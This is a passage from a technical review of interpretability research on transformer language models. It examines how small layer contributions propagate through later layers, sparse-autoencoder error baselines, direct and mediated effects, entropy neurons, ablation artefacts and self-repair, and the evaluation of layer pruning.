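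$$\sum_t \lVert h'_{k,t} - h_{k,t} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert v \rVert = R$$

where $h'_{k,t}$ and $h_{k,t}$ are the states at token $t$ with and without the vector. Because the length of $v$ is fixed, this amounts to searching for the highest absolute gain. The search does not use the model's answers or any description of a desired behaviour.

Even so, some of the vectors it finds change behaviour in ways people can interpret. Mack and Turner trained one on a single arithmetic prompt for Qwen-1.8B, and it made the model write out its reasoning. Accuracy on other problems of the same kind rose from 11 to 63 per cent. *ARENA4.0 Capstone*, a replication on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, found a few vectors that made the model answer in a particular foreign language.

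A learned vector has little effect if its length $R$ is too small, and the model writes nonsense if $R$ is too large. Mack and Turner's impression is that random vectors have no useful range of lengths, and that random vectors as long as the interesting learned ones at most change the wording of the answer.

This is good evidence that trained models have directions along which a modest early change has a large and coherent effect. But a large change in later layers does not always change the substance of the answer. When Mack and Turner trained 32 perpendicular vectors on a request that Qwen-14B-Chat refuses, most only changed how the model worded its refusal. MELBO also does not show that layers normally make changes along the directions it finds, because the search can find directions that never occur when the model processes ordinary text.

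### The dispute over sparse autoencoder errors

Sparse autoencoders provided an accidental test of how models respond to small, non-random changes. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates a residual stream vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers use these directions as candidate features. The sum never matches the original vector exactly, and the difference is the autoencoder's error.

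In early 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced the stream vectors of GPT-2 small with an autoencoder's approximations. Gurnee also tried moving the original vectors the same distance in random directions. The approximations changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random moves did, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Gurnee called the approximation errors pathological because they seemed to fall in the directions that did the most harm.

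In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) argued that the comparison was unfair because Gurnee's random vectors were isotropic (every direction was equally likely), while real stream vectors vary much more along some directions than others. They therefore drew pairs of random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real states, and used the difference between the two vectors in each pair as the direction of the change. They tested this on about two million tokens.

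These random changes had much more effect than isotropic ones of the same length. At layer 6, they changed the predictions almost as much as the autoencoder errors did. At other layers, the errors sometimes had a larger effect than these random changes and sometimes a smaller one, and Lee and Heimersheim could not explain why. Most of the apparent pathology therefore came from comparing the errors with isotropic changes.

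The autoencoder's feature directions all had more effect than isotropic directions, but whether they had more effect than the new baseline's matched random directions depended on the type of autoencoder and on how many directions it used at once.

Later work supports the view that the errors are structured, unlike isotropic noise. According to *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, a linear function of the original state can predict about half of the error vector and more than 90 per cent of its length.

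### Choosing a random baseline

An example shows how misleading isotropic noise can be. Suppose 100 of a stream's 4,096 dimensions contain 90 per cent of its variance. Later layers have a gain of 3 in these dimensions and 0.5 in all others. A difference between two real states has 90 per cent of its squared length in the 100 dimensions, so its typical gain is

$$\sqrt{0.9 \times 3^2 + 0.1 \times 0.5^2} \approx 2.9$$

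An isotropic vector has only 100/4,096, or 2.4 per cent, of its squared length there, and its typical gain is

$$\sqrt{0.024 \times 3^2 + 0.976 \times 0.5^2} \approx 0.7$$

An experimenter who used isotropic noise would report that this model damps small changes, although it nearly triples the changes that occur in practice.

Matching the covariance removes this problem, but the direction must not accidentally include the original state. An earlier baseline moved the stream from its original state $x$ towards another state $x'$ by adding a multiple of $x' - x$. This subtracts part of $x$, which removes some of what the model had already represented. Lee and Heimersheim found that such changes had more effect than changes along the difference between two unrelated states.

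Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) used the earlier baseline in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. They started from real states in GPT-2 small and moved them toward either another real state or a covariance-matched random one. The later state moved fastest after a change of about 21 toward the real state and about 26 toward the random one. This suggests that models respond to something about real states beyond their covariance. But when Lee and Heimersheim used differences that left out the original state, real and covariance-matched directions had almost the same effect.

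For small changes, we should expect them to be similar. If $\delta$ has an average of zero and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and does not depend on the text whose Jacobian is $J$, then

$$\text{average of } \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 = \operatorname{tr}(J \Sigma J^{\top})$$

The right-hand side depends only on the covariance, so real differences taken from other texts must have the same average squared effect as random vectors with matching covariance. The two averages can differ only if the changes are large enough for the response to be nonlinear, or if the experimenter rescales each vector to the same length.

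Rescaling might explain why Olmo and colleagues got a different result. They found that, from layer 3 of GPT-2 onwards, the loss was more sensitive to changes along differences between real states than along isotropic or covariance-matched random directions. A few extreme states could inflate the covariance so much that nearly every matched random vector points partly towards them, while most real differences do not.

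### Do layers write along sensitive directions?

These results suggest that tests with isotropic noise understate how much later layers amplify real contributions, because the directions in which the residual stream varies must come largely from what layers write. In Gurnee's comparison, a structured change produced 2.2 to 4.5 times as much divergence as isotropic noise. If divergence grew with the square of the change, the gain would be about 1.5 to 2 times as large.

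*From Stories to Features* (2026) provides more direct evidence that layers treat directions of high variance differently. It changes an MLP's input by a tenth of the input's typical length and measures how much the output changes along the same direction. At block 10, the MLP offset 19 per cent of the change for vectors that represent concepts and 34 per cent for random vectors. In later blocks, MLPs began to reinforce changes, and they did so at an earlier block for concept vectors than for random directions. In general, the more the states varied along a direction, the less the MLP opposed a change in it. The measure leaves out any response at right angles to the change, so it does not give the full gain.

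Variance is an imperfect guide to sensitivity. In *Shaped SAEs*, Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) averaged the Jacobian from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B to the final layer over 1,000 texts. A small number of directions had most of the gain, as in the whole-model products described earlier. They stress that the stream's variance along a direction is not directly related to how strongly later layers transmit it. When they kept only the 1,536 most strongly transmitted of the stream's 2,304 dimensions, concepts became easier to read from the stream with a few features. This suggests that the sensitive directions hold much of the meaningful information.

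However, Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring layers often partly cancel each other's contributions, so later layers may damp some real contributions more than random noise. Sensitivity also depends on the current state. Finlayson and colleagues found that in Llama, the region where changes are stretched little is much larger around English states than around Chinese and Greek ones. The same turn could therefore move a Greek state out of its region but leave an English state inside its own.

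Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the gain along the contributions that a standard language model's layers write with the gain along matched random directions. Fernando and Guitchounts found chance-level overlap between neighbouring layers, but they compared the directions in which a layer's output responds most to a change in its input. The layer's contribution may point in a different direction, so their finding does not settle the question.

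The closest result comes from *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026), which studies models that apply the same layers repeatedly. In a model built from MLPs, it compares the model's actual updates with the single direction that later steps amplify most. The updates favour that direction very slightly, with a median squared cosine similarity of 0.0000255, about 2.7 times the value for random directions. Later steps would have to amplify the component along that direction about 200-fold to make it as long as the original update. Other sensitive directions could together matter more.

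An experiment on a standard model could fill the gap by slightly shrinking a layer's contribution on one text and tracking the difference through the later layers. It would then make two other changes of the same length on the first text, one along the layer's contribution to a different text and one along an isotropic random vector. If the changes along both real contributions grew more than the random one, the layer would generally be writing in directions to which later layers are sensitive. If the change along the first text's own contribution also grew more than the change along the other text's, the layer would be writing in directions to which later layers are sensitive in that particular context. For large changes, a baseline matched only to the covariance of the layer's contributions could not replace the contribution from the other text, because it would miss any nonlinear response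 to the exact form of real contributions.

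## Whether a small layer works through later layers or directly

A layer that barely turns the residual stream can be indispensable even if no later layer amplifies what it adds. Slightly changing the construction by Hinostroza and colleagues gives an example that is not in their paper. The stream now has four coordinates. The first two are the logits of class 0 and class 1, and every token starts at (0, 1, 0, 0). The first layer adds 100 to the third coordinate, the second layer adds 2 to the first coordinate, and the third layer adds 300 to the fourth.

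| | Full model | Cosine score of the layer | Without the second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 1, 0, 0) | | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| After the first layer | (0, 1, 100, 0) | 0.99 | (0, 1, 100, 0) |
| After the second layer | (2, 1, 100, 0) | 0.0002 | |
| After the third layer | (2, 1, 100, 300) | 0.68 | (0, 1, 100, 300) |
| Answer | class 0 (right) | | class 1 (wrong) |

Removing the second layer changes the answer, even though the layer has by far the lowest score and later layers don't amplify its change. The runs with and without it differ by a vector of length 2 right after the second layer and by the same vector at the end, so the absolute gain is 1. The relative gain is only 0.32 because the third layer increases the stream's length from about 100 to about 316.

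If the model normalises the final state, it divides the state by its root mean square, about 158. This leaves the two logits 0.006 apart and gives class 0 a probability of 50.2 per cent, so the unembedding matrix needs larger weights to compensate. A matrix that multiplies both logits by 350 raises the probability to 90 per cent. A small contribution can therefore have a large direct effect if the unembedding matrix gives a lot of weight to its direction.

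A low score combined with heavy damage, as in OLMo's layer 16, is therefore evidence of amplification only once someone has ruled out a large direct effect. To do so, one can remove the layer while holding all later layers' contributions at their original values. The share of the effect that disappears is the mediated fraction:

$$1 - \frac{\text{effect of removal with later layers held fixed}}{\text{effect of removal}}$$

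This fraction is 0 for the logit of class 0 in the example above. In the original construction, removing the second layer lowers that logit by 101, of which 1 is direct, so the fraction is 0.99.

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports a partial version of this test. The researchers removed one attention head and froze four later heads that seemed to depend on it. Those four heads carried little of the effect, with a mediated fraction of 0.03 compared with −0.04 for four control heads. But the removed head may still have worked through the MLPs or through many other heads, which were not frozen.

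A mediated fraction near one does not prove amplification. Suppose a layer adds 2 to a coordinate that has no direct effect on the logits, and a later layer moves this 2 to the first logit. The whole effect is indirect, but the change is no larger than before. Showing amplification also requires measuring the gain.

### Early and late layers in Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues measured how much skipping a layer affects later layers, but they did not freeze the later layers. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers.

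Most late layers in this model make smaller contributions relative to the stream than early ones. The drop comes abruptly near the middle and is especially large for attention. The contributions also change direction at about the same depth. In the first half, except in the earliest layers, they tend to point against the stream, which removes part of what is already there, while in the second half they tend to point along it.

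The change of direction lowers the cosine scores of late layers even further. A contribution a tenth as long as the stream has a cosine score of 0.005 when it is at right angles to the stream and 0.002 when it is at 45 degrees.

In the skipping test, they measured the response of each later layer $l$ to the removal of layer $s$ by

$$\frac{\lVert (h_{l+1} - h_l) - (\bar h_{l+1} - \bar h_l) \rVert}{\lVert h_{l+1} - h_l \rVert}$$

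where bars mark the altered run. As described earlier, skipping a late layer hardly changed what later layers added, but it moved the output about as much as skipping an early layer did.

The combination suggests a direct effect because the final state is a sum. If $c_l$ is the contribution of layer $l$, skipping layer $s$ changes the final state by

$$h_L - \bar h_L = c_s + \sum_{l > s} (c_l - \bar c_l)$$

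The first term is the direct part, and the sum over later layers is the indirect part. If the later layers add nearly the same vectors as before, the sum may be small, leaving mostly the direct part. Skipping an early layer changes many later contributions a lot, and the sum of these changes can be much longer than $c_s$.

But small changes in many layers can add up. Suppose 40 layers follow the skipped one, each layer's contribution is as long as $c_s$, and each contribution changes by 5 per cent. The indirect part is then about a third as long as the direct part if the changes point in unrelated directions, and twice as long if they all point the same way. Csordás and colleagues did not report the sum of these changes, but their figures are maxima, so the typical change in each layer must have been smaller.

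In a second version of the test, Csordás and colleagues skipped the layer only for tokens up to a chosen position and measured the effect only on later tokens. The layer's contribution can reach those tokens only through attention in later layers, so any effect is indirect. Skipping layers in the second half barely changed the computation at later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top, and it affected predictions at those tokens much less than skipping early layers did. A late layer's contribution at a token therefore seems to matter mainly for the prediction at that same token.

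They also turned the stream at each layer directly into a prediction by applying the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix, a method called the logit lens. From about the middle of the model, these predictions moved steadily closer to the final one, and their five most likely tokens increasingly matched the final five. This suggests that early layers also work indirectly because the unembedding matrix cannot yet turn the early stream into a good prediction, so later layers have to convert what early layers write.

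In a third version of the experiment, Csordás and colleagues tested whether layer $l$ uses what layer $s$ wrote. They subtracted layer $s$'s contribution, $c_s$, from the input of layer $l$ and recomputed only layer $l$, without passing the change on to other layers. (The paper's formula subtracts the whole stream $h_s$, but the text describes subtracting the layer's contribution.) For effects on later tokens, only a few pairs of layers stood out, and they were not necessarily close together. The researchers suggest that such pairs form mechanisms like induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated passage by looking up what came next the first time.

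This version excludes effects that pass through intermediate layers. If skipping layer $s$ changes what layer $l$ adds, but subtracting $c_s$ from the input of layer $l$ does not, then layer $l$ must be responding to changes in the layers between them. In the skipping test, early layers affected later ones broadly, but few pairs stood out in this version, so early layers probably have much of their influence through the layers in between.

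### How far the pattern holds

The finding that late layers matter about as much as early ones for the current prediction seems to conflict with the pruning experiments, which removed many late layers with little harm, but the choice of measure may explain the difference. For the output too, Csordás and colleagues took the largest change in probabilities at any token, which depends heavily on how close the competing tokens' probabilities are. If two tokens each have a probability of 50 per cent, shifting one logit by 1 changes the probabilities by 23 percentage points. If the leading token has 99 per cent, lowering its logit by 1 changes them by only 1.7 points. A late layer could therefore change the probabilities as much as an early one at its most affected token, but much less on average.

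The difference between early and late layers also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, in the instruction-tuned 70B model and, less strongly, in Qwen 3 8B and 14B. In Qwen 3 32B, however, early layers hardly used one another's output from earlier tokens. The model started combining information across tokens at about layer 40, and a single layer gathered much of what many earlier layers had written. In such a model, an early contribution can remain in the residual stream for dozens of layers before it has an effect. That effect is indirect, but it does not grow from layer to layer.

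Later studies have reused these tests. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) estimates how much of its depth a model uses by finding the layer where contributions stop pointing against the residual stream and start pointing along it. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the skipping test and the version without propagation to Llama and Qwen models, and finds that later layers reuse information from intermediate layers and that the outermost layers have less influence on later computation.

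In their protein-model experiments, Siji and colleagues measured effects only at positions where they had not skipped the layer, so their layer-to-layer results also cover only the indirect route. A late layer with weak effects in that test could still matter a lot for the prediction at the position where it was skipped. In the five families that do not generate proteins from left to right, some early layers also had weak effects. Siji and colleagues suggest that these layers may prepare features that affect other positions only later.

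### Direct and total effects of single components

Researchers have compared direct and total effects more often for attention heads and MLPs than for whole layers. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) made an early large-scale comparison in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* They studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, picks the letter of the right answer in multiple-choice questions.

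They calculated the direct effect of all 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLPs on the logit of the correct letter, relative to the other three letters. Just 45 of these components, 32 heads and 13 MLPs, accounted for 80 per cent of the summed positive direct effects. They measured the total effect of each of the 45 by replacing its output with the one it produced on a different question and recomputing the later layers.

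The total effects matched the direct effects "only somewhat". The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. Lieberum and colleagues could not explain this, but suggested that later layers might weaken logits that are too strong. A head in layer 24 had a small direct effect but a very large total one. It brings information about the correct answer's text to the last token, where later heads use it to attend to the correct letter. Some heads in GPT-2 small also affect the answer indirectly, by redirecting the name movers.

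This comparison probably understates how common indirect effects are, because Lieberum and colleagues chose the 45 components for their large direct effects. A component that worked only through later layers would have been left out. The total effects were also hard to interpret because they varied widely between questions, and almost all 45 components had a negative total effect when the correct letter was B.

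Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, traced direct and indirect routes separately in GPT-2 small. They used sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 32. To test a component's direct effect, they replaced only what it sent to the logits with its output on a sentence whose first year ended in 01, while later layers still received its normal output.

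The MLPs in the last four layers and one attention head had the largest direct effects. But these MLPs also worked through one another, and the last one relied mostly on the three before it. Several earlier heads worked mainly through the MLPs. When only the routes that Hanna and colleagues had identified carried the true start year, the total probability of valid years still exceeded that of invalid years by 72.7 percentage points, compared with 81.7 in the normal model.

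The direct effect of these heads is misleading about their role. Multiplied by the unembedding matrix, their output raises the logit of the start year, here 32, which is not a valid answer. The MLPs then use this output to raise the logits of later years.

More recent results vary by task. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that, on its everyday reasoning problems, the direct effects of attention heads correlated strongly with the effects of removing them. Direct effects are therefore a good way to rank heads on those problems, but the correlation does not rule out amplification, because it would be perfect even if later layers tripled every head's direct effect.

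By contrast, *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* found heads with large direct effects whose removal harmed the models' answers no more than removing random heads did. The models had to answer questions about a sentence hidden in a long text, and these heads strongly raised the logit of the correct answer while drawing on parts of the text outside that sentence. The study scored the written answers, though, so it would not have detected a drop in the logit that didn't change the wording.

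### When the effect depends on the rest of the run

The size of a total effect can also depend on which run the experimenter alters. The experimenter can put a head's output from an altered text into the run on the original text, or its original output into the run on the altered text. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the two results differ by an interaction term, which measures how much the head's effect depends on the rest of the model.

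An earlier head's effect can depend on which run its output is swapped into. Suppose the earlier head sets a later head's attention weight, and the later head's output is that weight times the value it retrieves. On the original text the weight is 1 and the value is 5, while on the altered text both are 0. Putting the earlier head's altered output into the original run lowers the later head's output from 5 to 0. Putting the earlier head's original output into the altered run raises the weight to 1, but the value is still 0, so the later head's output stays at 0.

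In GPT-2 small, the two methods ranked attention heads almost identically (rank correlation 0.996) when the texts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. On the greater-than task the correlation was 0.51, and in GPT-2 XL it was 0.10. Lieberum and colleagues tested Chinchilla in only one direction, so the other direction might have given a different ranking of total effects.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues interpret a positive interaction as the rest of the model amplifying a head's effect. They found a positive interaction for a head that redirects the name movers and a negative one for a name mover. This kind of amplification differs from a gain above one. In the two-head example, the interaction is 5 whether the earlier head's signal is long or short. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove that the interaction is zero if the output depends linearly on the stream within the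 range of the changes. A linear later layer can still have a gain of 100, so later layers can amplify a change even when the interaction is zero.

### Acting through the final normalisation

A contribution can also affect the output by changing the divisor in the final normalisation. Direct effects calculated with a fixed divisor don't include this effect. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found neurons in the last MLP, known as entropy neurons, that rely on it.

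Suppose the final state is (4, 3, 0), and the two logits are ten times the first two coordinates divided by the state's length. The length is 5, so the logits are 8 and 6, and the first token has a probability of 88 per cent. If a neuron adds 12 to the third coordinate, the length rises to 13 and the logits fall to 3.1 and 2.3. The first token is still the more likely one, but its probability drops to 68 per cent. If the divisor were held at 5, the logits would stay the same and the neuron would seem to have no effect.

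Real models have directions like this third coordinate. GPT-2 small's stream has 768 dimensions, and about a dozen of them have almost no influence on any logit. Entropy neurons have unusually long output vectors that lie almost entirely in these directions.

Stolfo and colleagues measured a neuron's effect by setting its activation to its average value and recording the change in prediction loss, once with the divisor free to change and once with it fixed. For 100 random neurons in GPT-2 small, the two results were about the same. For six entropy neurons they differed substantially, and in some cases fixing the divisor left only a small fraction of the effect. Stolfo and colleagues also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. Disabling them changed how confident the model was but rarely which token it ranked first.

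Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) confirmed the mechanism in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They replaced every normalisation in GPT-2 models with a linear operation that has a fixed divisor, fine-tuning the models as they did so, and prediction loss rose only slightly. Disabling the three strongest entropy neurons in the altered GPT-2 Medium no longer had any effect.

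Baroni and colleagues also checked how accurately the fixed-divisor method estimates the direct effects of attention heads. In the original GPT-2 small, its average error was 49 per cent of the average direct effect. Much of this error may not affect the prediction. If all logits were around −35, a 1 per cent change in the divisor would shift each by about 0.35, but a shift shared by all logits doesn't change the softmax output. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested newer models by deleting sentences from yes/no questions and found that only a small part of the effect passed through RMSNorm.

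This route is unlikely to explain how a layer with a small contribution can determine the answer. If a layer adds a vector with 5 per cent of the final state's length, the state's length changes by at most 5 per cent, which rescales the logits by about 5 per cent at most. Rescaling also leaves the order of the logits unchanged, so a model that always picks the most likely token would pick the same one.

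An earlier component can have a larger effect on the divisor by changing how strongly entropy neurons activate. In GPT-2 small, one entropy neuron becomes more active when a passage repeats, which makes the model less confident in its prediction. Stolfo and colleagues held this neuron at its average activation from the first time through the passage, and the entropy of the predictions, a measure of uncertainty, fell by up to 70 per cent. Disabling a single induction head in layer 5 substantially reduced the neuron's activity.

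## What removing a layer measures, and what to measure instead

Because size predicts a layer's importance poorly, Hinostroza and colleagues propose judging each layer by how much accuracy the model loses without it. This directly measures how deleting the layer affects accuracy on a given test. It is less informative about what the layer does in the intact model, because removing the layer also changes what later layers do, which can exaggerate or hide the removed layer's role.

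### How removal can overstate a layer's role

Removing a layer sets its contribution to zero, which may be a value that later layers never received in training. Suppose a layer adds 10 to a coordinate $x$ that is otherwise 0, and does so on every text, so its contribution carries no information about the text. A later neuron computes $\max(0,\ 8 - x)$ and adds the result to the logit of a wrong answer. In normal runs $x$ is 10 and the neuron adds nothing. Without the layer, $x$ is 0 and the neuron adds 8 to the wrong logit, which may change the answer. Replacing the layer's contribution with its average over many texts would change nothing, because the average is also 10. The model needs 10 added to $x$, but a constant could add it.

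Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily interventions produce unnatural states. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. Both $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ are natural, but replacing the second coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with that of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which lies outside the disc. They also found that three common ways of editing a network's internal state produced unnatural states in practice. They did not test layer removal, but nothing about removal keeps the altered state close to natural ones.

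An unnatural state is harmless if the directions in which it is unusual don't affect later layers. It can mislead researchers if it activates pathways, such as the neuron above, that natural states never use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) provides test cases in which the harmful interventions are known, and scores methods for detecting them.

Removing a layer with a low cosine score usually changes the residual stream only a little. The removal can then ruin the output by putting the stream in an unnatural state only if later layers respond strongly to that small change, so this explanation overlaps with amplification.

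### How removal can understate it

Later layers can also compensate for a layer's removal. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues studied this in a 32-layer Chinchilla model with seven billion parameters. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. At the last token, they replaced the output of one attention or MLP part with its output on other prompts. They then calculated how this changed the direct effects of all later parts on the most likely token's logit.

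For most prompts and layers, the total effect of such a replacement was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since the replacement can also disrupt later layers. In one example, McGrath and colleagues replaced the attention output at layer 18, and attention at layer 20 then raised the token's logit more than before. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the leading token, also lowered it less. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads.

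In the middle layers, these responses restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit, so removing an attention part that directly adds 2 to a logit would lower that logit by only about 0.6. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect.

Compensation may be weaker in larger models. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used sentences like the one about Mary and John and set the output of the heads that retrieve the right name to zero. They split the result into parts:

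$$H = D - R - B - N$$

Here $D$ is the direct contribution that was removed, and $H$ is how far the right name's lead over the wrong one fell. $R$ is the gain from heads that normally suppress the right name and now suppress it less. $B$ is the net change in the contributions of all other attention heads and MLPs, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation. When ten heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, the model recovered 0.97 logits, of which 0.32 came from $R$ and 0.51 from $B$.

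They then compared six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order, each time removing heads with a direct contribution of 0.5 logits. The 410-million-parameter model recovered about 0.55 logits, so its preference for the right name ended up slightly stronger than before. The 12-billion-parameter model recovered only about 0.12. The small model recovered more partly because its heads suppress the right name by about 1.1 logits in normal runs, compared with 0.2 in the large model, so it has more suppression to release.

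This result concerns attention heads on one task. Size is clearly not the only factor, since the seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model recovered much more on factual prompts. But the result suggests that removal experiments on small models may be poor evidence about large ones.

### Repair, or an opposition that was always there

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that "self-repair" is usually a side effect of how later components respond in every run, rather than a reaction to damage. In the earlier toy example, a later layer subtracts four fifths of what an earlier one adds. Removing the earlier layer also removes that subtraction, so the later layer would seem to repair 80 per cent of the damage, although it follows the same rule in both runs.

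To test this, Ahmad and colleagues asked four models with seven to nine billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that accounted for more than half of the total effect on the verdict. They moved these neurons' activation in steps from its normal value to its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and then past it. At each step, they measured how much 81 later components contributed to the verdict.

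For 68 of the 81, the contribution changed roughly linearly with the strength of the neurons' signal. Of these, 52 opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted to three strengths also predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. If a component switched on only after damage, its contribution would have stayed flat at first and then risen.

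This is good evidence for the argument on one task, within the normal range of the neurons' activations. It doesn't rule out true backups, because Ahmad and colleagues picked components linked to words such as "true" and "false", and more drastic changes may trigger other responses. But in Patrawala and colleagues' scaling experiments, a whole layer's opposition to the layer before it also changed almost linearly with the size of that earlier layer's contribution.

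If this is right, much of self-repair is ordinary damping. The response in later layers that shrinks a small change also shrinks the effect of removing a component, which makes that component look less important.

Ahmad and colleagues also point out that setting a component to zero changes its signal by an uncontrolled amount. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. Only setting it to the midpoint, 2, removes the signal. Setting it to 0 on either statement makes it signal "false" more strongly than it normally does on the false one.

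### Relevance changes as layers go

A layer's relevance also depends on which other layers are present. If two layers do the same job, a model can lose either one but not both.

Hinostroza and colleagues saw such shifts when they removed eight of Mistral's 32 layers, using accuracy on MathInstruct's mathematics problems to choose which ones. When they removed the eight that had seemed least relevant in the full model, accuracy was 0.22. When they removed one layer at a time and remeasured the relevance of the rest after each removal, they removed a different set of eight, and accuracy was 0.44.

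Layer 17 was moderately relevant at first but became highly relevant after later layers were removed. Several layers had seemed harmful because the model did better without them, but they became neutral or useful once layer 23 was removed. Removing layer 23 also made layer 31 less relevant, and Hinostroza and colleagues suspect that layer 31 had been correcting harm done by layer 23.

The cosine score misses most of this because it depends only on a layer's own input and output. Removing a layer therefore cannot change the scores of the layers before it.

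### Choosing layers by measured accuracy

The same researchers compared ways of choosing what to remove from LLaMA-3-8B, using eight multiple-choice tests. For each test, every method used that test's training questions to choose a quarter of the model to remove, and the researchers did not fine-tune the model afterwards. The table shows the mean accuracy over the eight tests. The means for removal all at once were calculated from the researchers' results for the separate tests.

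| How they chose the layers | One at a time | All at once |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the layer | 67.5 | 60.6 |
| Cosine score | 59.5 | 59.9 |
| Perplexity without the layer | 54.9 | 55.5 |
| Gradient-based estimate | 52.4 | 49.0 |
| Nothing removed | 70.0 | 70.0 |

Choosing layers by measured accuracy clearly worked best when layers were removed one at a time, but it was hardly better than using the cosine score when they were removed all at once. More than half of the gain from removing layers one at a time came from a single test, BoolQ. Measuring the effect of removing each layer from the full model therefore does not reliably predict the effect of removing several together.

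Perplexity without the layer also measures a total effect, yet it did worse than the cosine score. Three other measures, which compare the model's output with and without each layer, did no better than the cosine score, with means between 57.4 and 59.5. So measured accuracy did well in large part because it measures the same ability as the later test.

Results with different sample data confirm this. When Hinostroza and colleagues pruned the model once for all eight tests, using a mixture of their training questions, choosing layers by measured accuracy gave a mean score of 65.0, and choosing them by cosine score gave 60.1. With web text as the sample, the means were 50.2 and 59.7. With questions from PIQA alone, measured accuracy gave a mean of 56.3, and the pruned model scored only 27.8 on MMLU, close to guessing, because a measure that responds to one task is a poor guide to pruning for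 others.

Fine-tuning after pruning removes much of the difference. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect model 100, the results after fine-tuning were:

| Share of the model removed | Chosen by accuracy | Chosen by cosine score |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60.5 | 59.6 |
| 50% | 42.2 | 31.2 |
| 75% | 12.2 | 9.3 |

The near-tie at 25 per cent does not show that the two methods found equally dispensable layers, because fine-tuning on each test's own questions more than made up for the missing layers. The original model scores about 55 on the same scale without fine-tuning, and even models that had lost random layers reached about 45. At 50 per cent, MMLU alone accounts for nearly half of the gap between the two methods.

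Measuring accuracy is also slow. Removing a quarter of LLaMA-3-8B took 4.6 hours on average using measured accuracy, compared with about 9 minutes using the cosine score. Removing eight of the model's 32 layers one at a time requires $32 + 31 + \dots + 25 = 228$ evaluations of a shortened model, while the cosine score needs only one pass over the sample for each layer removed. Hinostroza and colleagues estimate that removing half of a 70-billion-parameter model using measured accuracy would take between 1.1 and 8.5 days on two H100 chips, depending on the sample.

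### Reasoning tasks revisited

Gromov and colleagues inferred that deep layers do more complicated computation, because pruning immediately hurt Llama-2-70B's performance on GSM8K and HellaSwag but not on MMLU. Hinostroza and colleagues repeated the comparison on LLaMA-3-8B. When they used measured accuracy to choose which layers to remove, the model's accuracy on HellaSwag stayed above 75 per cent with 22 per cent of its layers removed, and removing two layers barely hurt its performance on GSM8K.

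At least some of the early damage therefore came from removing the wrong layers. However, the cosine score was only partly responsible. Gromov and colleagues removed a single block of consecutive layers, and the fall on HellaSwag was also gentler when Hinostroza and colleagues used the cosine score to remove layers one at a time. HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test, so the result is weak evidence about reasoning that a model has to write out.

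### Damage that multiple-choice tests hide

He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, compared the two kinds of test directly. They removed eight attention parts or eight MLP parts from Mistral-7B-Instruct:

| Model | Five multiple-choice tests | Five tests that require writing | GSM8K alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 69.3 | 22.3 | 48.4 |
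| Without 8 attention parts | 69.8 | 13.2 | 36.2 |
| Without 8 MLP parts | 64.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Without the eight attention parts, the model did slightly better on multiple choice but lost two fifths of its score on writing. Without the eight MLP parts, it could complete hardly any of the writing tasks.

To find out why, they followed the effect of removing parts of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct through three stages. The stream's direction usually changed little, and the direction of the vector of logits changed even less. The probabilities changed much more. If removal changes the logits by $\Delta z$, the divergence between the old probabilities $p$ and the new ones $q$ is approximately

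$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}_p(\Delta z)}{2T^2}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are. The variance weights each token by its probability, so only changes to likely tokens matter much.

He et al. describe this as the softmax amplifying the change, but part of the difference comes from how they measure it. Suppose a model has 150,000 possible tokens with logits of typical size 2, and two leading tokens with a probability of 50 per cent each. Raising one leading logit by 1 gives the vector of logits a cosine score below one in a million, but raises that token's probability to 73 per cent. The measures differ because the cosine score counts all 150,000 logits equally, while the probabilities here depend on only two.

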